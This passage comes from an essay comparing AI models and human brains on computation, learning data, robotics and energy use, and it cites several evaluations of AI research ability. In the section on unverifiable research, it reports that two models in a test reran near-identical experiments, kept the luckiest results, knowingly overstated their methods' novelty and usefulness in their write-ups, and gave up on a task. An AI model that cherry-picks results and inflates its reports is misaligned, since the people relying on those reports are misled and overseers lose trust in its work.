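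On Carlsmith's lower estimate of the brain's computation, the machine's use of computation compares much less favorably with a brain's. One copy writing 62 tokens per second performs about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, an eighth of a brain's rate, but its training took more than a thousand times as much computation as a person's brain performs in a lifetime. If this estimate is right, these proofs don't show that intelligence needs less computation than a brain performs, at least when training is counted.

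The agents were also loosely connected, sending one message for about every 48,000 tokens they wrote. If each message was 4,000 characters long, the group exchanged about 34 kilobytes per second, tens of thousands of times less than the 1.6 gigabytes per second estimated earlier between the two halves of a brain. The chips that run a single copy need fast links, but they still take up far more space than a cortex. Research mathematics evidently doesn't require a cortex's density, though Dettmers could reply that a theorem prover, like a pocket calculator, may be very good at one thing without being generally intelligent.

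### Research that no program can check

Models do much worse without an automatic check on each step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

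On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when training time was equal. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results, and their write-ups presented the methods as newer and more useful than they were.

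Knowing the human method helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the method, got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also knew the method and tried to build it, but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 couldn't match the original even when given the paper's text.

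*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of each of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on more ordinary office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

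Dettmers would expect these kinds of mistakes, but nothing in the tests links them to a shortage of computation. A model that picks out its luckiest run has enough computing power to avoid this, and the transcripts showed that both models recognised what they were doing. Bigger models may still do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure, so a gap found in October may not last long.

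### Learning from less

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million by the age of 20. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters trains on about 15 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many as that person.

The gap between the amounts of data that people and language models learn from nearly closes if we count everything the senses take in. At Cannell's figure of a million bits per second, a person takes in about 4 × 10^14 bits over 20 years of 16-hour days. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so 20 trillion tokens carry at most 3.4 × 10^14 bits. But people born blind learn to talk and reason well without most of that sensory input, so its absence from text can explain only part of the gap.

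Dettmers's argument is stronger here than it is on mathematics. A learner can sometimes make up for scarce data by doing more computation on each example. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 6 × 10^29 operations in 20 years, about 200 times as many as the largest training run, and that might be why it needs so few words. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it would perform only about 1/5,000 as many operations as the training run. People would then be learning from less data with less computation, so they would have to have a better method or a head start from evolution.

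People also keep learning while they work. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while customers use it, so new information remains available to it only in the text it is processing or in saved notes. One reason is that chips can read the weights from memory once for several customers only if those customers all use the same weights.

### Driverless cars and robots

Dettmers counts physical work as part of general intelligence. A machine's size and power use matter most for this kind of work, because a car or a robot has to respond in real time using a computer it can carry.

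A self-driving car carries its own computer because networks get congested and connections fail, so it must be able to steer and brake without help. Light-speed delay is too short to be the reason. A signal to a data centre 500 kilometres away and back spends 5 milliseconds in the fibre, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 7 centimetres.

Driverless taxis already carry passengers on American city streets. An electric car uses roughly 8 kilowatts at 50 kilometres per hour, so a computer that drew 1 kilowatt would cut its range by about a ninth. At the H100's efficiency, that computer could perform 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is about as much computation as Carlsmith attributes to a brain, but less than a 500,000th of Dettmers's estimate. Driving uses only some of a person's abilities, though, and most people can hold a conversation while they drive.

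Robots that handle objects have further to go. A factory arm can repeat one movement all day, but a robot clearing up an unfamiliar kitchen has to deal with wet plates, soft packaging and drawers that stick. Training data is also scarce, because people have written trillions of words but recorded very little of what their hands feel.

A lack of onboard computation may be another reason robots are clumsy. A mouse climbs, balances and handles seeds with roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person. Scaling Carlsmith's estimate down by that factor gives 10^12 FLOP/s. A robot can carry far more computing power than that, so its clumsiness would be a problem of software, data and mechanical design. Dettmers's estimate, scaled the same way, gives 10^18 FLOP/s, which would require H100s drawing about 700 kilowatts. His position is therefore easier to reconcile with the performance of robots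 than with that of AI in mathematics, although driverless cars are evidence against it.

### Energy per prompt, task and training run

At 20 watts, a brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, or 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. A person can say about 100 words in that time. If the reply to the prompt is a few hundred words long, the machine used less energy than a person's brain would use while saying the same number of words.

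A median prompt is a small job, though, and agents can write billions of tokens. The energy estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof is guesswork because it depends on the same assumed model size as before. At a tenth of its peak rate, an H100 takes 0.02 seconds to do the arithmetic for one token, which uses 14 joules at 700 watts. For 130 billion tokens, that is about 500 megawatt-hours, or the energy 140 brains use in 20 years.

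Token prices give a rough upper limit on the energy used. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, so 130 billion would cost $6.5 million. If all of that were spent on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would buy 65 gigawatt-hours. The actual energy use should be much lower, unless the unreleased model is far more expensive to run than Astra.

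Research uses energy even when it fails. If the GPUs in Owen and Bye's test were H100s, each model's 3,000 GPU-hours of experiments used 2.1 megawatt-hours, about as much energy as a human brain uses in 12 years. Human researchers would also have needed GPUs for their experiments, so not all of this energy use comes from having a machine do the research.

Training is much larger. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, which at 700 watts is about 22 gigawatt-hours. For a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP on B200s at 40 per cent of their peak rate, the calculation is

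3 × 10^27 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 2.25 × 10^12 FLOP per joule) = 3.3 × 10^15 joules

or about 0.9 terawatt-hours. That would run about 260,000 brains for 20 years, and it leaves out cooling and everything in the building apart from the accelerators.

| Use | Energy | Time one brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| 3,000 GPU-hours of experiments | 2.1 MWh | 12 years |
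| Navier–Stokes proof (rough estimate) | 500 MWh | 2,900 years |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 22 GWh | 120,000 years |
| Largest training run of late 2026 (extrapolated) | 0.9 TWh | 5 million years |

The International Energy Agency puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, enough to power 2.8 billion human brains. The world's 8 billion or so brains use about three times as much. Much of the data centres' electricity ran websites, video, storage and other services unrelated to AI.

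### Why these comparisons are unfair

The 20-watt figure understates the energy human thought requires, because a brain can't work without a body. The brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy, so a person uses about 100 watts, and Google's prompt takes as much energy as a person uses in less than 9 seconds. A person also needs housing, transport and 20 years of care and teaching from other people. World energy use averages roughly 2,500 watts per person. At that rate, raising one person to the age of 20 takes about 440 megawatt-hours, nearly as much as the estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof.

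The energy figure for a single prompt makes machines look more efficient because it assumes that many users share the hardware. The 26 H100s that run Llama 3 70B at its maximum speed draw 18 kilowatts to write 234 tokens per second for one user, or 78 joules per token. A brain uses 20 watts for one person. The H100s can divide their energy among many users only if enough of them want answers at the same time.

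Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median prompt also leaves out training. A company can copy a trained model, while every child has to learn from scratch, so it is reasonable to divide the training energy among all the prompts the copies answer. A model that took 0.9 terawatt-hours to train would have to answer almost 4 trillion prompts, or about 4,000 from each of a billion users, to bring the training energy down to 0.24 watt-hours per prompt. Companies replace their models every few months, so training could easily use more energy per prompt than answering the median prompt does.

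The energy figures for brains and AI models leave out what it took to produce their starting points. A child's brain starts with a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and a model starts with text that people spent their lives writing. Alpöge and Claude also built on more than 150 years of other people's number theory.

Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without AI. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, one human brain will have matched the result using about 1.75 megawatt-hours per decade.
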